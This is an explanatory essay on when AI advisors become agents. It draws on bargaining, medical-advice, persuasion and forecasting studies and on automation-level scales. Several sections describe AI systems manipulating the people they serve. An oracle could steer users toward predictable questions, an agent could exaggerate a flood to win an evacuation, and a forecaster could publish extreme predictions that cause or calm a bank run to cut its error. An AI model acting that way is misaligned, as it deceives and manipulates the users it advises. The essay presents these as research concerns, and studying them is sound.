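In the comparisons of car brakes and insulin pumps, the systems that acted often had better sensors too. Language models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can give the same model the same information and change only whether a person or the software carries out its proposals. One such experiment suggests that people do better when they let the model decide than when it advises them. But the result is statistically fragile, and it comes from a game in which the model had all the relevant information the player had.

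### A bargaining game with three kinds of help

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a bargaining game in 81 groups of three. Each player starts with ten chips in each of four colours. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but the other colours are worth different amounts to different players, and players know only their own values. A player who values red chips more than purple ones can therefore gain by trading purple for red with someone who values purple more.

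In each of three rounds, every player proposes one trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones. The other two privately accept or decline, and if both accept, the software picks one of them at random. A player's surplus is how much their chips have gained in value by the end.

Everyone played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The advisor recommended an offer, which the player could send, edit or ignore. The coach commented on an offer that the player had already drafted. The delegate made the offer itself, and the player could not change or veto it. Players could also get the same kind of help when responding to offers. They could refuse help on any turn, and their opponents could not tell whether an offer came from a person or the model.

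The delegate is an agent in the sense used so far, although the player decides each turn whether to let it act. It received nearly the same prompt as the advisor. The main differences were the description of its role and what the software did with its output.

Zhu and colleagues scored each group by dividing its total surplus by the largest surplus it could have achieved if all its players had known each other's values. Groups without AI scored 0.537 on average. When the model played all three seats in a simulation, it scored 0.595. The table shows how much each kind of help changed the group's score and how many players said they would choose it if they played again.

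| Kind of help | Change in group score | p-value | p-value after correction | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.006 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 44% |
| Coach | +0.026 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 15% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 0.033 | 0.10 | 19% |

The other 21% preferred no help at all.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the help had no effect. With three comparisons, a low p-value is more likely to appear by chance. Correcting for this raises the delegate's p-value from 0.033 to 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the evidence by calling the delegate's gain significant.

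The groups without AI came from an earlier study with the same rules and pay, so only the comparison between the three kinds of help is randomised. In the one analysis that compares the delegate with the advisor directly, the delegate's users gained 0.030 more each, with a p-value of 0.28. That analysis also adjusts for how often players and their opponents used the AI, so it isn't a simple test of the difference, but it gives no firm evidence that users gained more with the delegate.

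The effect is also suspiciously large. Players handed the model 48.5% of their offers in the delegate games. The model's advantage over human groups was 0.058, so using it for about half of the offers might be expected to add about 0.028. The estimated gain is three times that, and it puts the delegate groups at 0.621, above the score of the model playing alone. A mixture of people and models may bargain better than either, but chance is a simpler explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.01 to 0.16, which includes 0.028.

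### Did people filter out the good offers?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to a "human filter". In their account, the model proposes good trades under all three kinds of help, but people with an advisor or a coach ignore the proposals or make them more cautious.

With the advisor available, players asked for a recommendation on 54.9% of their offers. They sent 70.6% of those recommendations unchanged, but when they edited one, they made the trade smaller 49.1% of the time and larger 37.1%. The coach had less influence. Only 30.5% of its users changed their offer after reading its comments, and players kept their original decision to accept or decline 96% of the time.

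However, the edits to the advisor's offers were small, averaging about half a chip in trades of 12 or 13 chips. The accepted trades also suggest that most of the delegate's advantage came from something other than these edits.

| Kind of help | Accepted AI-assisted offers | Joint gain per trade | Accepted unassisted offers | Joint gain per trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 158 | $3.20 | 157 | $2.68 |
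| Coach | 157 | $2.90 | 200 | $2.75 |
| Delegate | 160 | $3.29 | 186 | $3.11 |

AI-assisted offers were almost as numerous and as good with the advisor as with the delegate. Multiplying the number of trades by the gain per trade gives about $506 for the advisor and $526 for the delegate. Unassisted offers produced about $420 in the advisor games and $578 in the delegate games. Offers that people made without the AI therefore account for roughly $158, or 88%, of the total gap of about $179. If filtering of the AI's offers were the main cause, most of the gap should be in the AI-assisted trades.

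Two results cast doubt on Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that the delegate's bolder offers improved the whole market, including trades between people who were not using it. The advisor games had nearly as many AI-assisted trades of nearly the same quality, yet their unassisted trades did not improve. Players also didn't gain significantly more when their opponents used the AI for more of their offers (p = 0.44).

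Skilled bargainers may also have been more likely to turn the delegate down, a possibility the paper acknowledges. Players who never used it for an offer averaged an individual score of 0.218, compared with 0.201 for those who did. This could explain why unassisted offers looked so good in the delegate games. But the same people played with all three kinds of help, so it could explain a higher total only with a further assumption, such as that weaker players were more willing to hand over a turn than to take advice on it.

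The advisor may also have changed how people responded to each other's offers. Players who used it accepted 40.3% of the offers they received, while players in the same games who did not use it accepted 49.8%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's reasoning made people more selective. An advisor that makes everyone more selective can reduce the number of trades even if nobody changes its proposals.

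Time pressure probably mattered as well. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the model took more than ten seconds to reply. A player with an advisor then had less than 50 seconds to read the recommendation, compare it with their own idea and perhaps edit it, while a player with a delegate had nothing left to do. When there is a real deadline, the time a person needs for review is a disadvantage of advice. But the experimenters chose this deadline, and someone negotiating a lease by email would have days to review a recommendation.

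The game also suits delegation because the model has all the relevant information that the player has. Its prompt included the player's private values, everybody's chips and the history of trades. A player could add only their own judgement, and people in this game tend to favour small or equal swaps that seem fair. Such caution may be worthwhile with a colleague you will meet again, as Zhu and colleagues point out, but it earned nothing in a short game between strangers who knew each other by names like "Bear".

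### Why do people prefer to be advised?

Players who preferred the advisor often said they liked its help and still felt in control. The paper relates this to experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output. Zhu's instructions also gave players no information about how well the model bargained, so some may have been sensibly cautious. Players' use of the two systems differed less than their stated preferences. They used the advisor for 54.9% of their offers and the delegate for 48.5%, although more than twice as many said they would choose the advisor again as said the same of the delegate.

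Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people about more everyday matters. The participants first read three chatbots' advice on eight dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. They then considered six new tasks, including apologising to someone, donating to charity and screening job applicants. For each task, they said which chatbot, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would allow to act for them.

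Participants rejected all three chatbots in 12% of the choices about consulting one and 38% of the choices about letting one act. Both questions concerned the same six tasks, so differences between tasks can't explain the 26-point gap. Participants refused to let a chatbot draft a message for them to review 27% of the time, but this part of the study used different situations.

Participants refused to let a chatbot act almost as often in choices about personal communication (37%) as in those about donations, job applicants and online moderation (40%). This suggests that they did not object mainly to a machine deciding what happens to other people.

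All the tasks were hypothetical, with no real jobs or apologies at stake, and participants could not see what the chatbots would have done in the new situations. This could bias the result in either direction. People may delegate a hypothetical apology more readily than a real one, but they may also refuse an unfamiliar service that they would soon get used to.

Park and colleagues also varied what the chatbots recommended. They measured each participant's values with a questionnaire and built three chatbots. The first used those values to argue for the option the participant favoured, the second argued for the same option from a competing value, and the third used the participant's own values to argue for the opposite option. When reading advice, participants chose the third chatbot most often, in 40% of cases. That preference disappeared when they had to choose a chatbot for the new tasks.

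A natural explanation for this is that a person can learn from a good argument against their own inclination and still ignore it, but once the chatbot has acted on that argument, it is too late to disagree. A user may therefore not want a good advisor as their agent. The study can't confirm this explanation, because the situations and the information available changed along with the chatbot's role.

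### What gets lost between the person and the advisor?

The model in the bargaining game received its information automatically. A chatbot that advises the public usually has to get its information from the user, so information can be lost both before and after the chatbot gives advice.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured both losses in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios to treat as their own and asked which conditions might be responsible and what care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted one of three language models. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines or websites they trusted. Doctors had drawn up the correct answers in advance.

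The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. This table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Model | Model alone, with the full scenario | Model in conversation with a participant | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

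On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario. One came up in 69% of conversations with participants, but in less than 35% of the participants' answers. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using a model. If a third of the people using a model succeeded, that would mean about 47% of the control group did.

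The models did worse at choosing the right level of care, getting it right 56.3% of the time on their own. People using them got it right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out how they went wrong. In 16, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. Several participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The models also responded inconsistently. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

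Unlike the filtering Zhu and colleagues describe, the loss after the conversation doesn't seem to have come from participants rejecting advice they knew to be good. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. This is understandable, since people who could tell these conditions apart would have little need for the advice.

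The gap between the models and their users may be somewhat exaggerated. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, which favored longer lists, and a model answering alone may well have listed more conditions than a participant did. Some of the loss also comes from conversation itself. When a language model played the patient in place of the participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with an average of 94.9% for the models given the full scenario.

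The "model alone" condition also did not test an agent, because people had already done the sensing, as in the test of MYCIN. Three doctors had written and revised each scenario until they agreed that the right level of care was unambiguous to a professional. An AI with the authority to call an ambulance would still have to find out about the headache, and that authority would not help if the patient forgot to mention it. Letting the AI act could remove only the second loss, the one between its suggestions and the user's decision.

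Doctors deal with the first loss by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance they have to cover. In a classic study it cites, the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking a history agreed with the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. Patients usually know enough for a diagnosis, but it takes a skilled questioner to find out what they know.

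### Have newer models closed the gap?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. Current models know more medicine and may also be better at asking questions. No one seems to have repeated the study with human participants and newer models, so we don't know how much of the loss remains.

Tests without human participants can't settle this. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the urgency of a patient's problem. The results depended partly on whether the models had to choose from fixed answers or could reply freely. The format changed the results by 6.4 percentage points across five models, and by 14.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the patients' messages were scripted, and in Bean and colleagues' study,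 results with simulated patients were unrelated to how well real participants named conditions in the same scenarios.

The most relevant newer evidence is *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which invited 5,960 American adults to prepare for a medical appointment with a chatbot. Some received a chatbot with minimal instructions, and others received one of two structured versions that led them through preparation steps. The study calls the structured versions agents, but they only helped people prepare, so they were advisors in the sense used here. Clinicians judged conversations with the structured versions more comprehensive and better suited to the patient's health than those with the minimal chatbot, and about equally safe. People who used the structured versions were also more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to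 ask.

Patients can feel prepared without the right illness having been identified, and these patients were about to see a doctor anyway. Still, the result suggests that a better-designed conversation can recover some of the missing information without giving the AI more authority.

### When does the person improve the result?

The evidence is mixed on whether involving a person improves on an AI acting alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. However, the combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also did relatively better at creating content than at making decisions.

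This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. Weaker performers have to guess which suggestions to accept, as the participants in the medical study did. Few of the experiments tested planned ways of handing decisions to the AI, as Zhu and colleagues note, so the meta-analysis mostly shows what happens when a person makes the final decision.

Professional training does not guarantee that a person will work well with an AI advisor. *Exploring patient trust* describes a trial in which 50 physicians did not reason significantly better with a language model than with their usual resources, although the model did well on its own.

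Advice from a language model can also improve people's answers. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did. The students may have known enough medicine to describe the case properly and recognise a plausible answer, but the trial wasn't designed to test that. The improvement over unaided students also doesn't show that the students added anything to what the model could have done alone.

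### What would make advice better than delegation?

Suppose that an AI's proposal is right with probability a. The person reviewing it wrongly rejects a right proposal with probability r and catches a wrong one with probability c. To keep things simple, assume that rejecting a right proposal always leads to failure and catching a wrong one always leads to success. If the AI acts alone, it succeeds with probability a. If it advises, the chance of success is a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c. Advice is therefore better when

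(1 − a)c > ar

The left side is the share of all cases in which the person corrects a mistake, and the right side is the share in which the person spoils a good proposal.

A better AI makes this condition harder to meet, even if the reviewer is as careful as before. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of good proposals and the AI is right 60% of the time, the reviewer only has to catch more than 7.5% of its errors to raise the success rate. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer has to catch more than 45%. At 99%, even a reviewer who caught every error would lower the success rate, because they would correct one case in a hundred and spoil about five.

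This treats all failures as equally serious. If the reviewer of the 99% AI catches half of its errors, the reviewer blocks about ten good actions for every bad one. That is not worthwhile for chip trades, but it is if the AI is paying invoices and a wrong payment costs more than ten times as much as a delayed one.

The simple formula also underrates people, because a person who rejects a proposal normally does something else instead. In the advisor games, an accepted offer was worth $3.20 with AI assistance and still worth $2.68 without it. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and its reviewer rejects 10% of good proposals and catches half of the errors. Under the simple assumptions, review lowers the success rate to 86%. If the reviewer's own choice is right 70% of the time after rejecting a proposal, the success rate is 90.8%, slightly higher than the AI's 90% when it acts alone.

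For a user who approves everything out of habit, as some users of coding agents do, r and c are both zero, so the result is the same as with delegation but takes longer.

The strongest argument for having an AI advise rather than act is that the user knows things the system doesn't. Suppose an assistant proposes accepting a dinner invitation for Thursday because the user's calendar is empty. The user remembers promising to look after a neighbour's child that evening and rejects the proposal. Users are very good at catching such mistakes, and they have little reason to reject the assistant's other suggestions.

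People often can't list such facts in advance, but they recognise one when a proposal conflicts with it. If the user had put the promise in the calendar, the assistant could have declined the invitation on its own. The value of review therefore depends partly on how hard it is to give the system the person's knowledge beforehand.

A person can have all the relevant information and still not see what it implies. In Bean and colleagues' study, participants had the complete scenario in front of them, while the model had medical knowledge but received only what they typed. Neither could easily check the other, and participants could not reliably tell which of the model's suggestions fitted the scenario.

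Designers can also try to reduce how often people reject good proposals. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people AI advice that was always sound on a series of personal finance decisions. Participants who considered themselves experts accepted less of it over time, apparently because weighing each recommendation against their own opinion was tiring. When the AI withheld its advice on some decisions, these participants accepted more of the advice it did give, while people who thought they knew little about finance tended to accept less.

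Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the AI displays its intended action and carries it out unless the user objects within a set time. A busy user who does nothing would then let through good proposals that would otherwise have gone unapproved, but also bad ones. The arrangement therefore benefits from human knowledge only if people look at the proposals that matter. Zhu and colleagues warn that much of the benefit of delegating disappears if users feel they have to check every action.

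## Does an advisor act on the world through the people it advises?

When a program recommends a drug and a physician prescribes it, the recommendation is one of the causes of what happens to the patient. One could object that advisors therefore also act on the world, by changing what people do, and differ from agents only in needing a person to complete the action.

### The case for calling an advisor an agent

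*Agents Situated in Environments* accepts this conclusion. Its examples of agents include "a diagnostic advising system whose perceptions and actions are mediated by human beings". It calls an agent semi-autonomous if a person may supply what it perceives and carry out the task, so MYCIN would be a semi-autonomous agent. The chapter therefore treats the difference between advising and acting as a difference between kinds of agent, and the disagreement so far is mostly about what the word "agent" covers.

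Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From AGI to ASI* that an oracle answering questions in a persistent world is an agent whose actions are pieces of text. It has less control than a robot and can do less at a time, but they think the basic safety problems remain. An oracle whose only goal is to make fewer errors in its future predictions could learn more, but it could also make the world easier to predict, or manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers.

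*Advanced nonagent* (Yudkowsky, 2016), an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, examines which part of an agent an oracle is supposed to lack. A standard agent observes the world, builds a model of it, predicts the effects of its possible actions, chooses the action with the best expected effects, and carries it out. A system that chooses its text for the effects it expects still takes this last step, even if it can only produce text and its users treat that text as suggestions. Writing the text is its action, and the users are part of the environment it is trying to change.

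Yudkowsky contrasts this with a "planning oracle", which chooses the plan that would be best if people followed it and ignores whether they will. If U is the value of the result and π is the plan, the planning oracle maximises E[U | do(π), people obey], while an ordinary agent maximises E[U | do(π)].

Suppose a town faces a flood. Evacuating everyone would save 100 lives, but there is only a 20% chance that the residents would agree. Evacuating only the low-lying streets would save 60 lives, with a 90% chance of agreement. Assume a rejected plan saves nobody. The planning oracle recommends the full evacuation because it would save more lives if carried out. The ordinary agent also accounts for the chance of agreement, so it recommends the smaller evacuation, which would save an expected 54 lives, compared with 20 for the full one.

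Most people would prefer the ordinary agent's advice here, since a sensible human adviser would also consider what the town will accept. But the same calculation can lead the agent to deceive people. If exaggerating the flood would raise the chance of a full evacuation to 80%, the agent would expect to save 80 lives by doing so.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even a system that only makes predictions, without recommending plans, can affect the world. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) points out that predictions often influence the outcomes they describe, and calls such predictions performative. If a bank's model predicts that a borrower is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely, as when drivers avoid a road because of a predicted traffic jam.

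A published forecast can change the outcome it predicts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that this problem invalidated any economic forecast published with enough authority. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a history of the idea, later scholars replied that a forecast can allow for its own influence. As long as the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast will equal the outcome it causes.

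Suppose that rumours are spreading about a bank, and a well-known system publishes a forecast of the share of depositors who will withdraw their money. Some will withdraw in any case, and others will do so if they expect a run. If f is the forecast share and w is the share who actually withdraw, suppose that

w = 0.1 + 0.8f

If f is the share of depositors the system predicts will withdraw, an accurate forecast must satisfy f = 0.1 + 0.8f. The only solution is 0.5, so if the system predicts that half of the depositors will withdraw, half of them will. If it predicts that nobody will, 10% withdraw. This second forecast is wrong by only 10 percentage points, and it prevents 40% of the depositors from joining the run, compared with the accurate forecast.

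A system designed to be accurate would therefore publish 0.5, and one designed to protect the bank would publish 0. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) observes that the loss function, the measure of error a system learns to minimise, can encode either aim. Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately despite these effects, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable, as the prediction of 0.5 is here.

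A system can also cause the run without having any goal about withdrawals. Suppose that similar rumours arise every month, and the system always forecasts the share that withdrew the month before. If its first forecast is 0, 10% withdraw. Its next forecast is therefore 10%, which leads 18% to withdraw, and a forecast of 18% then leads to 24.4%. After ten updates the forecast is about 45%. The forecasts approach 50%, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable because retraining on the outcomes that forecast produces would leave it unchanged.

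A stable forecast does not always have the lowest error. Suppose the loss is the average squared difference between the forecast and each depositor's action, with withdrawing counted as 1 and staying as 0. A forecast of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 for every depositor, so the loss is 0.25. If the system forecasts 0, it is right about the 90% who stay and wrong by 1 about the 10% who withdraw, so the loss is 0.1. If it forecasts 1, 90% withdraw and the loss is again 0.1.

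A system that learned to minimise this error would avoid the accurate forecast and publish one of the extremes. Calming the depositors and causing a panic would give it the same error. Some ordinary measures of error therefore reward oracles for making the world more predictable, which is the behaviour that concerns Genewein and colleagues. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example with a biased coin whose bias increases with the forecast. The forecast with the lowest expected error overstates the bias, because overstating it makes the coin easier to predict.

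When a forecast affects the outcome, more than one forecast can be accurate. Suppose 10% of a bank's depositors always withdraw their money, 10% never do, and the rest withdraw only if the system forecasts that more than half will. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would then both come true, and a system that aims only for accuracy would have no reason to choose the harmless 10%. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that an oracle answer such questions with a set of values, which reduces to a single estimate when the answer does not affect the outcome.

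### How far does advice move people?

The 0.8 in the bank example is invented, and it would be zero if people ignored the forecast. How much an advisor can do through its users depends on how strongly they respond to its advice.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of text written to persuade. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

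The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped to choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved participants 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI moved participants 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

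Another experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Participants gave more of their own money to charity because of what the model wrote, which is a clear case of acting through people.

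The effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants in the attitude experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they detected no effect on a new donation decision. However, brief persuasion can be enough to get a donation, and the charity keeps the money after the effect fades.

These results show how much influence a system can have through text, but not how much an ordinary chatbot has. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, and participants were paid to hold conversations that lasted a median of 10 to 14 minutes. Participants also hadn't asked for advice, so we can learn little from the experiments about how people treat an answer they have requested and could check.

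Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how a chatbot's advice affected people's answers to puzzles they could work out themselves. In three experiments with 1,372 participants, some had access to a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. They did not have to consult it or accept its answers. In the first experiment, access raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, accuracy with the wrong advice was roughly 31%.

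The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that participants accepted 80% of the chatbot's wrong answers. This figure presumably covers only the puzzles where they consulted it, because accepting 80% of all its wrong answers would have left their accuracy on those puzzles at 20% or lower. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback after each puzzle improved their results but did not eliminate the harm from wrong advice.

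Letting people check facts with other sources does not solve the problem either. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others never checked, depending largely on how much they already trusted chatbots. They also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm style. The reward was only ten pence per question, so people might check more carefully when more is at stake.

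People do not always follow AI advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports a pension investment experiment with 400 participants. For each extra unit of distance between people's initial choice and the AI's recommendation, about 0.93 of a unit remained in their final choice, which suggests that most people hardly moved. Unlike the puzzles, this decision has no answer that is correct for everyone, and savers may have firm views about how much risk they want to take.

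### When does influence become agency?

Influencing people is not enough to make something an agent. A road sign that warns of ice changes how thousands of people drive, but it would display the same warning even if drivers responded by speeding up. An advisor comes closer to being an agent when it selects its outputs for their effects, it can convey a lot to its user, and the user rarely rejects its advice.

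It can be hard to tell whether a system selects its outputs for their effects. Kenton and colleagues' test is whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects. The accurate bank forecaster would pass, since it would change its forecast from 50% to 10% if depositors stopped listening to it, but it doesn't choose its forecasts to increase or reduce withdrawals.

A better test for this purpose is to change the value of the outcome, as psychologists did when they made sugar pellets unpleasant to rats. Suppose the bank turns out to be a fraud, so depositors would be better off withdrawing, but everyone would still respond to a forecast as before. The accurate forecaster would still publish 50%, while one that was trying to help depositors would switch from 0% to 100%.

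This test would miss a forecaster that publishes extreme forecasts only to reduce its measured error, because such a forecaster has no preference about what happens to depositors. A tester could catch it by comparing its forecasts with the results. They would differ by ten points each time, even though an exactly accurate forecast was available. Some researchers hope to prevent this behaviour by training predictors to ignore the consequences of their answers.

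Language models are harder to classify than these forecasters. Developers train many chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, which favours replies for their effect on the reader. But a reply that earns approval need not lead the reader to do anything in particular. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to achieve a specific effect, which made them closer to agents than they would be when answering a question about the weather.

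How much a system can convey also affects its influence. MYCIN could give one physician a short list of drugs and doses, while a chatbot can send a stranger 300 words of argument within seconds and adjust the next message to the reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than elite debaters who had received extra coaching. But it kept about 70% of its effect on attitudes, even though the limit cut its messages from 294 words to 55.

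The last condition concerns the user, whose ability to refuse advice provides little protection if they accept good and bad advice equally often. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%, and the researchers found no advantage for the right one.

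The questions were difficult, with two possible answers, and a preliminary group got only 47% right, so participants had little basis for disagreeing. People can do better when they are able to judge the reasons for advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications.

Users also have to be willing to use their judgement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice that was usually wrong nearly eliminated people's willingness to leave a question unanswered. Offering money for accuracy partly restored it, which suggests that people could still recognise when they didn't know. Whether a user refuses advice can therefore change with the circumstances. The same chatbot may have much more control over a user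 who is tired or has little to lose than over one who will see the results and bear the consequences of mistakes.

### Where does the system end?

People disagree partly because they draw the system's boundary in different places. Even in a coding agent, the language model only produces text, and the harness, the software around the model, runs the commands and returns the results.

| What counts as the system | Coding agent | Advice chatbot without callable tools |
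|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Not an agent: it produces text, which other software executes | Not an agent: it produces text |
| The model and its software | An agent: it reads test results and edits files | An advisor: it displays text to a person |
| The model, its software and its user | An agent that includes a person | An agent, if the user acts on the advice and reports what happens |

Neither the narrowest boundary nor the widest separates the coding agent from the chatbot. If the boundary includes just the model, no language model is an agent, and a coding agent's model only advises its software. MYCIN and its physician together were an agent under the widest boundary, because they could examine a patient, choose a drug and change it if the patient got worse.

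The middle boundary does, because it includes everything that runs without a person and excludes the user. It also falls where somebody can still refuse.

A user cannot locate that boundary from what they see alone. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) defines an "agentic oracle" as a system that returns only an answer but may take many actions before doing so. Its internal state can change in the process, so a later question may get a different answer. Suppose a user asks such a system whether a program passes its tests. The system finds that one test fails, edits the program, runs the test again and replies "yes". An advisor might give the same reply, but this system has also changed the user's files.

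The system may also include software that acts on the model's predictions. If a bank's software automatically sets each borrower's interest rate from a predicted risk of default, the model only predicts, but the model and the software together act on borrowers without human intervention. They may still not be an agent in the full sense. If the software applies a fixed formula and would keep using it even if the higher rates caused more defaults, the system is following a routine.

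The middle boundary works less well when the user approves almost everything. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes two studies in which people could use AI for planning tasks. In one study, 53% of the responses were very similar to the AI's output, and in the other, 25% were. Participants often failed to notice that the output lacked important details, even when offered a bonus for the best response. A person who copies a plan without reading it is formally outside the system but contributes little more than the software that executes a coding agent's commands. Legislators face the same difficulty with recommendations that officials nearly always accept.

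Counting such a user as part of the system would reflect how the work gets done, but it would hide where the goal came from. Both MYCIN and the model in the donation experiment relied on a person to sense and act. MYCIN's physicians already wanted to cure their patients when they consulted the program. In the donation experiment, the researchers instructed the model to raise money, and the participants adopted that goal, if at all, during the conversation.

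## Where do today's AI systems and laws draw the line between advising and acting?

Many AI systems in use today fall between a pure advisor and a fully independent agent. An email assistant, for example, might write a reply but wait for its user to press "send". Engineers grade such systems on scales of automation, but lawmakers usually have to decide whether a rule applies, and they have drawn the line in different places.

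### The ten-level ladder

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which studied how much a computer should help a person operate an undersea vehicle by remote control. Nobody could yet build a robot that did the whole job alone, so Sheridan and Verplank set out the options between full human control and full automation. Later researchers use a condensed version, given here as it appears in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011).

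| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
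| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

At levels 2 to 4 the computer is an advisor. At level 5 it has the means to act but lacks the authority. It gains the authority at level 6, because the person's silence counts as consent. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards.

The ladder describes one decision at a time. According to Johnson and colleagues, the original table was three pages long, and its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Sheridan later said that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. A whole product rarely has a single level. The hybrid insulin pumps are at about level 4 for meals, when they suggest a dose, and at level 7 or above for the rest of the day.

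Almost any machine looks fully autonomous if its task is small enough. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars, in which some entries could follow a road but not deal with traffic. Those cars failed the organisers' task, but they would count as fully autonomous if the task were only to follow an empty road.

Johnson and colleagues also doubt that a higher level always gives the computer more power. If a computer filters the options and the person has no other way to see them, the computer may control the outcome even though the person makes the choice. Suppose a recruiter asks a system to reduce 200 job applications to five. This is only level 3, but the system has in effect rejected 195 people whose applications nobody will read. A level 5 system that proposed each rejection with its reasons would leave the recruiter with more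 control.

### Other ways to grade a system

Sheridan revised the ladder with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gave each stage its own level of automation. MYCIN would score low on gathering information, since a physician typed in the findings, and high on analysis. It would be at level 4 for choosing a treatment and level 1 for giving it. A system can also automate action more than analysis. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) describes one that the user gives an action to, which it carries out entirely by itself before only suggesting what the user might learn from the data.

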